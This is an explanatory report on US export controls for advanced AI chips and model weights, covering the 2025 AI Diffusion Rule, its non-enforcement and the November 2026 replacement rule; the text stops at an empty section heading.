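# The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule that replaced it

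## How US export controls on AI chips work

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and for the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left its text in the regulations. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security repealed most of that text and replaced it with narrower controls in a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

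The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology with military uses. These controls are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A BIS "rule" is mostly a set of edits to the EAR. In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, BIS describes the rule as an expansion of existing chip controls plus a new control on model weights. Both that rule and its replacement are hard to understand without knowing the regulations they amend.

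Both are interim final rules, which take effect before the agency collects public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) favors this type of rule for chip controls because advance notice encourages stockpiling. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS argued that delaying the previous year's controls by six months would have given buyers in China time to acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts.

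### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) defines export in § 734.13 to include a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", even carrying a chip out in hand luggage. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, and the regulations call this a deemed export. A server that passes through one country on its way to another is an export to the final destination.

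The rules also cover reexports and in-country transfers, which can happen after an item first crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) defines a reexport as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer happens within a single foreign country. An older definition, reproduced in the University of Washington's *Transfer*, describes items passing from one person to another. The term now also covers a change in how the same holder uses an item. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the November 2026 rule relies on this broader meaning, so a data center that keeps its chips but starts using them for a restricted purpose can need a license. Export, reexport and in-country transfer all concern the item itself. A customer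 who rents time on a distant chip receives no shipment, and the official position has been that such renting is not an export.

Most advanced AI chips reach foreign buyers without entering the United States. NVIDIA designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make them. The foreign direct product rule still brings such chips under the EAR. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the Biden-era controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a product made abroad falls under US export restrictions if its maker used US-origin technology, software or equipment. Advanced chips are very hard to make without any of these. CSIS lists the American firms Synopsys and Cadence among the leaders in chip-design software, and KLA and Cymer among the suppliers of critical components for chipmaking machinery. The EAR contains several versions of the rule, each tied to particular items and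 to particular destinations or buyers. BIS can therefore widen or narrow the rule's reach by changing a list of countries.

### Classifying a chip

Whether an item needs a license depends first on its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Exporters normally determine this number themselves by comparing the item's technical characteristics with the entries on the Commerce Control List, and they can ask BIS for a ruling if they are unsure. In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology. Each entry gives the reasons for control and the countries to which each reason applies.

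ECCN 3A090 covers the chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them. One company objected that under 4A090 a single 3A090 chip could bring an entire civilian product under control. BIS refused to loosen the entry, saying that exporters could otherwise get around the chip control by soldering the chip into something larger. It did confirm that 4A090 applies to general-purpose computers, so the entry doesn't cover routers, which are telecommunications equipment, or DNA sequencing machines. Some products match the performance of 3A090 or 4A090 but belong under another ECCN, for instance because of their encryption functions. These go into paragraphs ending in ".z", with matching restrictions. Below, "advanced chips" means everything covered by 3A090, 4A090 or the ".z" paragraphs.

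The November 2026 rule calls the same family "advanced SI semiconductors". A footnote in the rule cites Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, as the reason for the term. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. This report uses "AI" instead of the new label, which does not change any technical threshold and is unrelated to the older use of "superintelligence" for machines that far exceed human ability.

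### Total processing performance

The regulations sort chips by a number called total processing performance, or TPP. BIS introduced it in October 2023 after companies complained that the previous measure depended on the word "operations", which neither the regulations nor the industry had defined consistently. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, a step that neural networks repeat an enormous number of times. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" usually equals the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones thus gets the same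 score at both bit lengths. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

NVIDIA's H100, a data-center chip released in 2022, shows how this works. NVIDIA gives the larger version of the chip (the SXM) a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, with an asterisk. Another edition of the data sheet, from NVIDIA (2024), explains the asterisk: the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips over zeros in the data, and real speed without it is half as high. The regulation counts only the speed without the shortcut. So the calculation runs:

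- 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second
- 1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figures give the same score (1,979 ÷ 2 × 16 = 15,832). At 64 bits, the precision that much scientific computing needs, the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a score of 4,288, which is below the main threshold of 4,800. But the exporter has to use the highest score, and the H100's is more than three times the threshold.

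If the controls used only TPP, buyers could get around them by buying many small, efficient chips. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters (counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors). The October 2023 wording combines the two measures as follows.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
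| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The entry covers chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming cards, only if they reach 4,800.

TPP can also be added up across chips to measure an order or a whole data center. License applicants state this total for each item they want to ship, according to a provision carried in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations. A server with eight H100s has a total TPP of 126,656, and a thousand H100s have about 15.8 million.

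### Licenses, exceptions and review policies

An exporter whose item, destination and customer trigger a license requirement can either apply to BIS for a license or use a license exception, which is a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. The October 2023 rule created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for the less sensitive controlled chips. It covers chips in 3A090.b that are meant for data centers, as well as chips in 3A090.a that are not meant for data centers.

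An applicant's chances of getting a license depend heavily on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies. Under a presumption of approval, BIS expects to grant the license. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Case-by-case review has no default. BIS can therefore loosen or tighten a control considerably without changing who needs a license. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though sellers still had to apply for a license.

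### Where, what for, and for whom

A destination control attaches to a country. To apply it the exporter needs to know the ECCN and the address. The addresses come in Country Groups, lists in a supplement to part 740 of the EAR, and advanced chips involve the following:

- D:1, countries that raise national security concerns, among them Vietnam
- D:4, countries that raise concerns about missile technology, among them Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
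- D:5, countries under a US arms embargo

The lists overlap, and China is on all of them. Morrison Foerster note that for export control purposes China includes Hong Kong but not Macau. Macau is not in D:5, so the rules repeatedly use the phrase "Country Group D:5 or Macau". From October 2023, an advanced chip needed a license for any destination in these groups, unless the country also belonged to A:5 or A:6, the lists of close allies and some other partners. An H100 could go to a German company in Germany without a license, but it needed one for the Emirates, with a presumption of approval, and for China, with a presumption of denial.

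End-use controls apply when the exporter has "knowledge" that an item will serve a particular purpose, so a server may need a license for one data center but not for the one next door. The regulations define knowledge broadly enough to include awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the control simply by not asking. BIS also publishes "red flags", warning signs that oblige a seller to look closer, and it added five in October 2023. Even so, end-use controls require much more work than destination controls from both sellers and the government, whose investigators have to establish what someone knew. The November 2026 rule uses a destination control for five more countries and an end-use control for data centers with Chinese customers.

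The third element is the headquarters test. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau counts as a company from that place, wherever its office or data center is. If the German buyer in the example above were a subsidiary of a Beijing firm, the chip would need a license. Without the test, a Chinese company could avoid the destination control by opening a branch almost anywhere.

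In 2026 a dispute arose over how firmly the test applied in practice. On May 31, BIS confirmed that sellers need a license to send advanced chips to any entity whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the entity itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) treated the statement as the end of an 18-month enforcement gap during which Chinese firms may have bought NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips without licenses, but it also reported that Trump officials disputed whether the gap had existed. The lawyers in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) saw the statement as more a clarification than a new restriction. In the November 2026 rule, BIS likewise describes the license requirement for such companies as existing law and its own new control as a "logical extension" of it.

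### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

Most of these controls date from two rules. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which created the controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them, together with an end-use control on items for supercomputers in China. Its stated purpose was to slow China's military modernization, and BIS later explained that AI models trained on such chips can help to design weapons and run surveillance. The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of its flagship chips for the Chinese market that exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, by CSIS's figures, but were otherwise very capable. Gina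 Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, warned that if the company redesigned a chip to stay below the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

The October 2023 rule replaced the data-exchange criterion with TPP and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. CSIS considers the original criterion a clear mistake, since a manufacturer could understate a chip's data-exchange speed or sell a chip whose speed the buyer could adjust later. It also faults BIS for underestimating what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The 2022 controls had focused on China itself, so Chinese buyers could still get chips through subsidiaries and partners abroad. The 2023 rule extended the license requirement to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count.

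In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, which now has its own paragraph, 3A090.c. By then, the remaining gaps in the controls had less to do with how the rules defined a chip and more to do with smuggling. CSIS cites investigative reports of smuggling on a large scale, with some bulk orders above $100 million and complete servers among the goods.

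## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

At the end of 2024, a seller could still ship H100s to most countries without a license, and a smuggler needed lax enforcement in only one of them. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license for every destination, including close allies, but allowed most of the trade through license exceptions, quotas and a program for pre-approved data center owners. The amount of paperwork depended on where the buyer and its parent company were located and how many chips the buyer wanted.

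BIS made the change by editing the EAR in two places. In the license requirement for the more powerful chips (3A090.a, 4A090.a and the matching ".z" items), it replaced the list of Country Groups with the word "worldwide". It did the same in the foreign direct product rule, so a chip made in Taiwan came under US jurisdiction whatever its destination. The old country list still applied to the weaker chips in 3A090.b.

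The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, or until January 15, 2026 for three paragraphs of security standards. BIS had argued in 2023 that delay encourages stockpiling, but it accepted a delay for this rule because the requirements were new, global and aimed at a fast-moving industry. It still began counting exports against the quotas immediately. Exporters never had to comply, because BIS told its enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

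### Three groups of countries

There were 18 close allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The list also included the United States, for a total of 19. Under BIS's two criteria for membership, the government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and local firms had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared interests of the United States and its allies.

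The most restricted group consisted of the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, plus Macau. Perkins Coie's law-firm summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, names 22 such countries, so the group had roughly two dozen members. Nothing changed for them, because they already needed licenses and BIS kept its presumption of denial.

All other countries fell into a middle group. The online register Digital Policy Alert, in *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, puts their number at about 120. The rule itself gives no number, and subtracting the other two groups from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves closer to 150. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes the middle group as running "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia". It included India, Israel, Singapore and most European Union members, including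 Poland and Portugal. Commentators soon called the three groups tiers 1, 2 and 3.

The AI Diffusion Rule made the headquarters test matter for far more companies. Since 2023, the test had applied to firms with a parent in China or another embargoed country. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gave the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that counts as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it. Under the new rule, having a Swiss or Indian parent also mattered. A Swiss bank could not buy chips for a data center in Frankfurt on the same terms as a German bank, even though the data center was in an allied country.

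### Sales to close allies

The German bank would have used License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). To qualify, a buyer, its headquarters and its ultimate parent each had to be in a listed country. The exporter first told the buyer the chips' ECCN and collected a signed certification, which each buyer gave only once. In it, the buyer agreed not to pass the chips to anyone located or based outside the listed countries without BIS's permission. It also agreed not to use them for purposes the EAR prohibits or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. After that, the exporter only had to note on each shipment that it was using AIA.

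AIA set no limit on quantity. When a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to send the certification to BIS. A buyer from an allied country that did not meet a condition of AIA could still apply for a license, with a presumption of approval. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the allies' access to US chips "essentially unrestricted", which is fair for hardware, but the promise about renting limited what an allied cloud company could do with the chips.

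### Small orders, factories and gaming cards

BIS created License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) for small orders. It allowed each recipient to receive chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, in any country outside Country Group D:5 and Macau. Officials described this as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit was 1,699 H100s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) set conditions that made the quota difficult to circumvent. Purchases from all sellers counted toward a single limit for the ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Chips had to go directly to the recipient, not through a distributor. The exporter had to collect a statement that the buyer was still under its limit and send BIS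 a copy within 30 days. Any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 202 H100s, required advance notice, and a buyer that used up its allowance had to tell BIS.

Chips shipped under LPP did not count against any country's quota. According to the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities and medical institutions. LPP would have spared a hospital in the United Arab Emirates the license application it had needed since October 2023 to buy even one H100. A Swiss hospital, which had not needed a license, would have had to start signing certifications.

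Two more exceptions exempted trade that BIS did not want to stop from the worldwide license requirement. License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing let private companies move chips between countries to develop, produce or store them, provided the finished goods went to customers outside D:5 and Macau. Without it, a chip would have needed a license for each trip between factory, packaging plant and warehouse. Companies that used it had to count the controlled items entering and leaving each facility. The second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, already covered chips that makers neither design nor market for data centers, such as those in powerful gaming cards. BIS extended it from the D:1 and D:4 countries to the whole world, again excluding D:5, Macau and companies based there.

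### Country allocations

A buyer in the middle group that wanted more than LPP allowed, and had no special status, needed an ordinary license. Its purchase then counted against a national quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. The quota was the same for each country in the group, including India and Iceland.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would review applications with a presumption of approval until the country's quota ran out, and under a policy of denial afterward. It would measure quota use by adding up the total processing performance (TPP) on the licenses it approved, starting in 2025. Older chips would not count, and a chip that broke down or left the country would drop out of the total. Each application had to include a purchase order or a similar contract, and a license would last one year instead of the usual four, so a company could not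 easily reserve part of its country's quota for chips it might never buy. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included a dashboard meant to show how much of its quota each country had used.

A government could double its country's quota to 1.58 billion TPP, about 99,800 H100s, by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. The White House described these arrangements more broadly, as aligning a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. The regulation had a paragraph for listing countries that had given such assurances, but it listed none when the rule was published.

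### Validated end users

Buyers made the largest purchases through the validated end-user program. Under this program, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) vets a company once, and exporters can then ship to it without individual licenses. The program originally covered other goods. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended it to data centers three months before the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the data center version into a universal and a national status. Chips bought under either status did not count against the country allocations.

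Universal status was open to companies based in the United States or an allied country. One approval allowed a company to build data centers anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, with 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. In exchange it had to keep its computing power within geographic shares, which included everything its parents and subsidiaries owned:

- at most 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allies
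- at most 7 percent in any single country of the middle group
- for American companies, at most 50 percent outside the United States

The number of chips these shares represent depends on how many a company owns. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 across the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as Brazil. To send more than that to Brazil, it would have had to buy more chips for the United States as well.

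National status was for companies based anywhere outside the embargoed countries, and it covered one country at a time. An Emirati company that wanted data centers in the Emirates and Kenya needed two authorizations, each with its own ceiling. The ceilings rose on a fixed schedule, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces:

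| Quarter | Ceiling per company and country (TPP) | In H100s, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
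| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Each figure is the total a company could have installed by that date, including chips from earlier years. BIS set the figures about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to require. Several companies could hold national status in the same country, and three together could have brought 960,000 H100s to Saudi Arabia by 2027, nearly twenty times the country's own allocation. The country caps that dominated press coverage therefore limited only buyers that BIS had not vetted.

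The vetting standards were hard to meet and filled a supplement of their own. The technical ones were close to those for sensitive US government systems. Data centers needed windowless server rooms and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year. Companies had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from China, and to screen staff who had worked for Chinese entities. An applicant for national status also had to list its current and potential customers and explain how it could verify that the chips stayed in the country. BIS suggested using ping times, because the time a chip takes to answer a signal from a nearby server puts an upper limit on its distance from that server.

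The rule was inconsistent about whether a company's government also had to take part. Under one provision, the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting national status, but the supplement required an arrangement between the two governments for eligibility. Under the stricter wording, a company in the middle group could not have earned this status on its own.

A validated end user also needed BIS's permission to train a model above the weights threshold outside the United States and the 18 allies, even if it had 320,000 chips. Without permission, it could still run such models for customers, and could fine-tune them using up to a quarter of the computing that went into the original training.

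### The control on model weights

Until January 2025, the EAR controlled the chips used to train advanced AI models but not the models themselves. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that the rule made the weights of closed frontier models controlled items for the first time. The new classification, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations, unless the developer had published them. BIS chose training computation because it correlates with capability and developers budget it in advance. It did not control smaller models, on the grounds that their weights were already on servers around the world.

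An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Running at 40 percent of that speed, the 49,900 chips in a full country allocation would take about two months to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The 1,699 chips in a year's LPP allowance would take nearly five years.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold at the time and judged that their benefits outweighed the risks for now. A developer could train a published model further without bringing it under control, as long as the extra training stayed within 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the original amount, whichever was higher. A closed model was also exempt if its training took less computation than would be needed to match the best open-weight model on common benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than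 one available for free. Each stronger open release could thus have raised the effective threshold and freed some closed models from the license requirement.

Exporting controlled weights required a license for every destination, with a presumption of denial for companies based outside the allied list. BIS reasoned that weights are easy to copy, so a single theft could spread a model permanently. License Exception AIA was again available to companies based in the United States and the allied countries. Unlike the exception for chips, it also let these companies hold weights in the middle group of countries if the facility met the security standards. The standards limited how fast data could leave the system. If an interface could let someone extract the whole model within six months, the operator had to restrict the interface to a few well-defined functions.

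A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad. BIS treated the data center as a plant, its advanced chips as the plant's major components and the weights as the plant's product. If the chips were subject to the EAR, so were the weights. A French company that trained a model in France on NVIDIA chips, with no other American involvement, would have needed to check US regulations before sending the weights to a customer in India.

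BIS also addressed a gap that let a foreign company have its American subsidiary rent computing power in the United States, train a model there and send the weights home. The rule added a red flag for cloud providers serving such subsidiaries. Providers were to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and either apply for a license or tell the customer to do so. BIS warned that a provider that did not might have aided and abetted a violation. The rule placed no new limits on using a model through an app or a programming interface, which gives users the model's answers but not its weights.

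### Why BIS wanted worldwide controls

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 were based on the view that even a few advanced chips were dangerous in certain hands. The AI Diffusion Rule also reflected concern about large numbers of chips anywhere. BIS expected the next generation of models to make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical or biological weapons and for hackers to mount serious attacks. Training such models took thousands of chips in one place. Clusters of that size are few, expensive and hard to hide, so controlling them seemed a practical way to control who could make the models.

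BIS considered a worldwide requirement necessary because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It argued that some risk of theft or diversion remained even with a vetted buyer in an allied country. The quotas were also meant to give officials and developers about a year to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before others could train equally capable ones.

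The rule also had an industrial purpose. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. The White House wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails". BIS acknowledged that US developers might need large clusters abroad, and that foreign firms would find useful applications that American firms would miss. It sought to reconcile these aims by offering chips in return for security commitments.

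### The debate in early 2025

NVIDIA criticized the rule on the day of its release. In a statement reproduced by the hardware site The FPS Review, the company's vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, objected that the controls would reach technology already common in gaming PCs. He predicted that they would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat, and said they were already doing damage before the compliance date.

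The complaint about gaming PCs was weak. Gaming chips above the threshold fell under the worldwide license requirement, but the expanded Advanced Computing Authorized exception let sellers ship them almost anywhere without applying for a license. The concern about competitiveness was more serious. Lost sales to countries in the middle group would hurt NVIDIA unless other customers bought the chips, and SemiAnalysis doubted that Western demand would be enough because H100 prices were already falling.

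Defenders replied that some of those sales were the problem. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that caps would reduce the surplus of chips in third countries, and so the supply that could reach China. Anthropic, an AI developer that buys computing power and does not sell chips, also defended the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule "essential to winning strategic competition with China" and to curbing smuggling, and urged the new administration to strengthen it. The rule never operated, so any estimate of how much smuggling the quotas would have prevented, or how many legitimate orders sellers would have lost, remained a prediction.

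Cloud companies had more varied interests. The geographic shares favored firms that already owned many chips in the United States, since each chip there allowed them to place more abroad. A company whose growth depended on a few large projects in the Gulf or Southeast Asia would reach the 7 percent limit much sooner. SemiAnalysis, under the subtitle "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears", predicted that Microsoft would gain from the rule and Oracle would lose.

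The administration answered that universal status replaced a series of separate license applications with one approval, and that 7 percent of a large company's capacity would likely amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. That estimate looks high, since a company would have had to own almost 2.9 million H100s for 7 percent to equal even 200,000 in one country. The figure is easier to reach if the chips are spread over several countries, up to the overall limit of 25 percent.

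Countries in the middle group objected to their status as much as to the limits on supply. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the rule put frontier AI off-limits to all but the United States and a select group of allies, and so implied a world order in which a few countries dominate the rest. It expected the attempt to restrict access to fail and perhaps backfire. BIS had published its criteria for choosing the 18 allies but no assessments of individual countries, so governments such as Poland's and Switzerland's had to guess where they fell short.

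One common reply was that the limits would affect only a handful of countries, because most of the world's AI data centers were already in the United States and the allied group. The National (2025), an Emirati newspaper, quoted a report that described this argument. The argument is true of existing capacity, but it does little to address the concerns of a country that has just decided to build. The better reply was that, under the rule's own figures, a country with a doubled allocation and several companies holding national status could have installed hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. However, most of this would have required an agreement with Washington, and the critics disliked depending on Washington.

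The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 public comments before the comment period closed in May. NVIDIA had appealed to the incoming administration from the start, praising the first Trump administration's record and looking forward to a return to that administration's policies. The Carnegie Endowment cautioned that Biden's successors would face the same security pressures and economic incentives that had produced the rule.

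## The May 2025 decision not to enforce the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS abandoned it in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS argued in two sentences that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." NVIDIA and critics in the middle group of countries had been making much the same complaints since January.

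Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He promised to share American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. BIS said it would publish a regulation formalizing the repeal and issue a replacement, but it gave no date for either. It published both in a single document eighteen months later.

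### The guidance issued the same day

BIS published three guidance documents alongside the announcement. They did not change the text of the EAR, but they affected what a company could later claim not to have known. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the result as additional diligence requirements, when most press coverage was about deregulation.

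The document on Chinese chips, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), relies on a part of the EAR that forbids anyone to buy, use, store or service an item while knowing that someone has broken the regulations in connection with it. BIS applied this prohibition to chips from Chinese companies that are powerful enough to fall under ECCN 3A090, and named three, Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that the designer probably used American software, or the factory used equipment based on American technology, so the foreign direct product rule brings the chip under the EAR. The designer then probably needed a license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips. BIS thought it likely that at least one of those licenses was missing. A company in any country that used such a chip without authorization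 therefore risked fines or prison. BIS made an exception for anyone who obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

BIS's press release at first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon removed that wording, as Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reported. The Chinese government still regarded the guidance as an attempted worldwide ban and threatened legal action against firms that followed it. A company with business in both countries could therefore risk action by the US government for using the chips and by the Chinese government for refusing them.

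BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven new red flags for sellers of American chips. Some apply to customers that had never received advanced chips before the first controls of October 2022, or whose orders rose sharply afterward. Others include a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the servers, and a large order bound for a home address. BIS also advised sellers to visit data centers or hire independent auditors, and to take extra care with sites above 10 megawatts.

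The remaining document dealt with renting. The official position that renting is not an export dates from a 2009 BIS opinion, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. In its policy statement, BIS (2025) did not change that position, but warned that a seller might need a license if it knew that a cloud provider would use its chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A data center that used chips it already owned for such training might also need a license, as might Americans who supported the training.

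However, the license requirement applied only when there was knowledge that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A Malaysian cloud company, for example, could train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer without triggering it. BIS added that it might still put foreign companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, for training models that could support such uses, even if the companies had broken no rules.

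### Announcing, declining to enforce and amending

An agency has to issue a new regulation to remove an existing one from the Code of Federal Regulations. Announcing a repeal only tells the public what the agency plans to do. A decision not to enforce has more practical effect, because companies stop expecting penalties, but their legal obligations don't change. The agency can also reverse that decision without amending the regulation.

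BIS was inconsistent about which of these steps it had taken. The web version of the press release said the Commerce Department had "announced" a rescission, while a PDF version dated the day before said it had "initiated" one. The department later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and issues legal opinions, that it had begun the repeal process and that the rule remained in the code until the process ended.

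GAO had asked because Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to know whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before they take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject them. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), published on May 12, 2026, concluded that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, since GAO knew of no steps the department had taken toward it. It found that the decision not to enforce was final. Because that decision also applied to every exporter and had no end date, it counted as a rule, and the department had to submit it to Congress.

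The Commerce Department objected that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. It compared the announcement to a 2018 Justice Department memo on prosecuting illegal border crossings, which GAO had exempted from the Act. GAO replied that the memo had changed how often prosecutors applied a law without suspending anyone's obligations under it.

A closer precedent was the Education Department's twelve-month waiver of the usual penalties for missed student loan payments. GAO had exempted that too, because the payments remained due and the penalties would return, but BIS did not intend to start enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule later. The Commerce Department also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with calling it an internal matter.

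*BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) predicted that GAO's decision would have little practical effect, because GAO cannot order BIS to enforce anything, but said that it added to the confusion. The law firm Pillsbury concluded from the decision that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in effect, because no valid action had exempted anyone from complying.

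The text survived so long partly because the administration could not settle on a replacement. Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Bloomberg, June 2026) that BIS had twice drafted rules that would have resolved the problems described below, but had implemented neither. Deleting the text without a replacement would also have been risky. Hawkins calls the AI Diffusion Rule the only regulation then on the books that broadly restricted AI chip exports. BIS had written the older controls on China into it, and a careless repeal could have removed those as well.

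### The license requirement that moved

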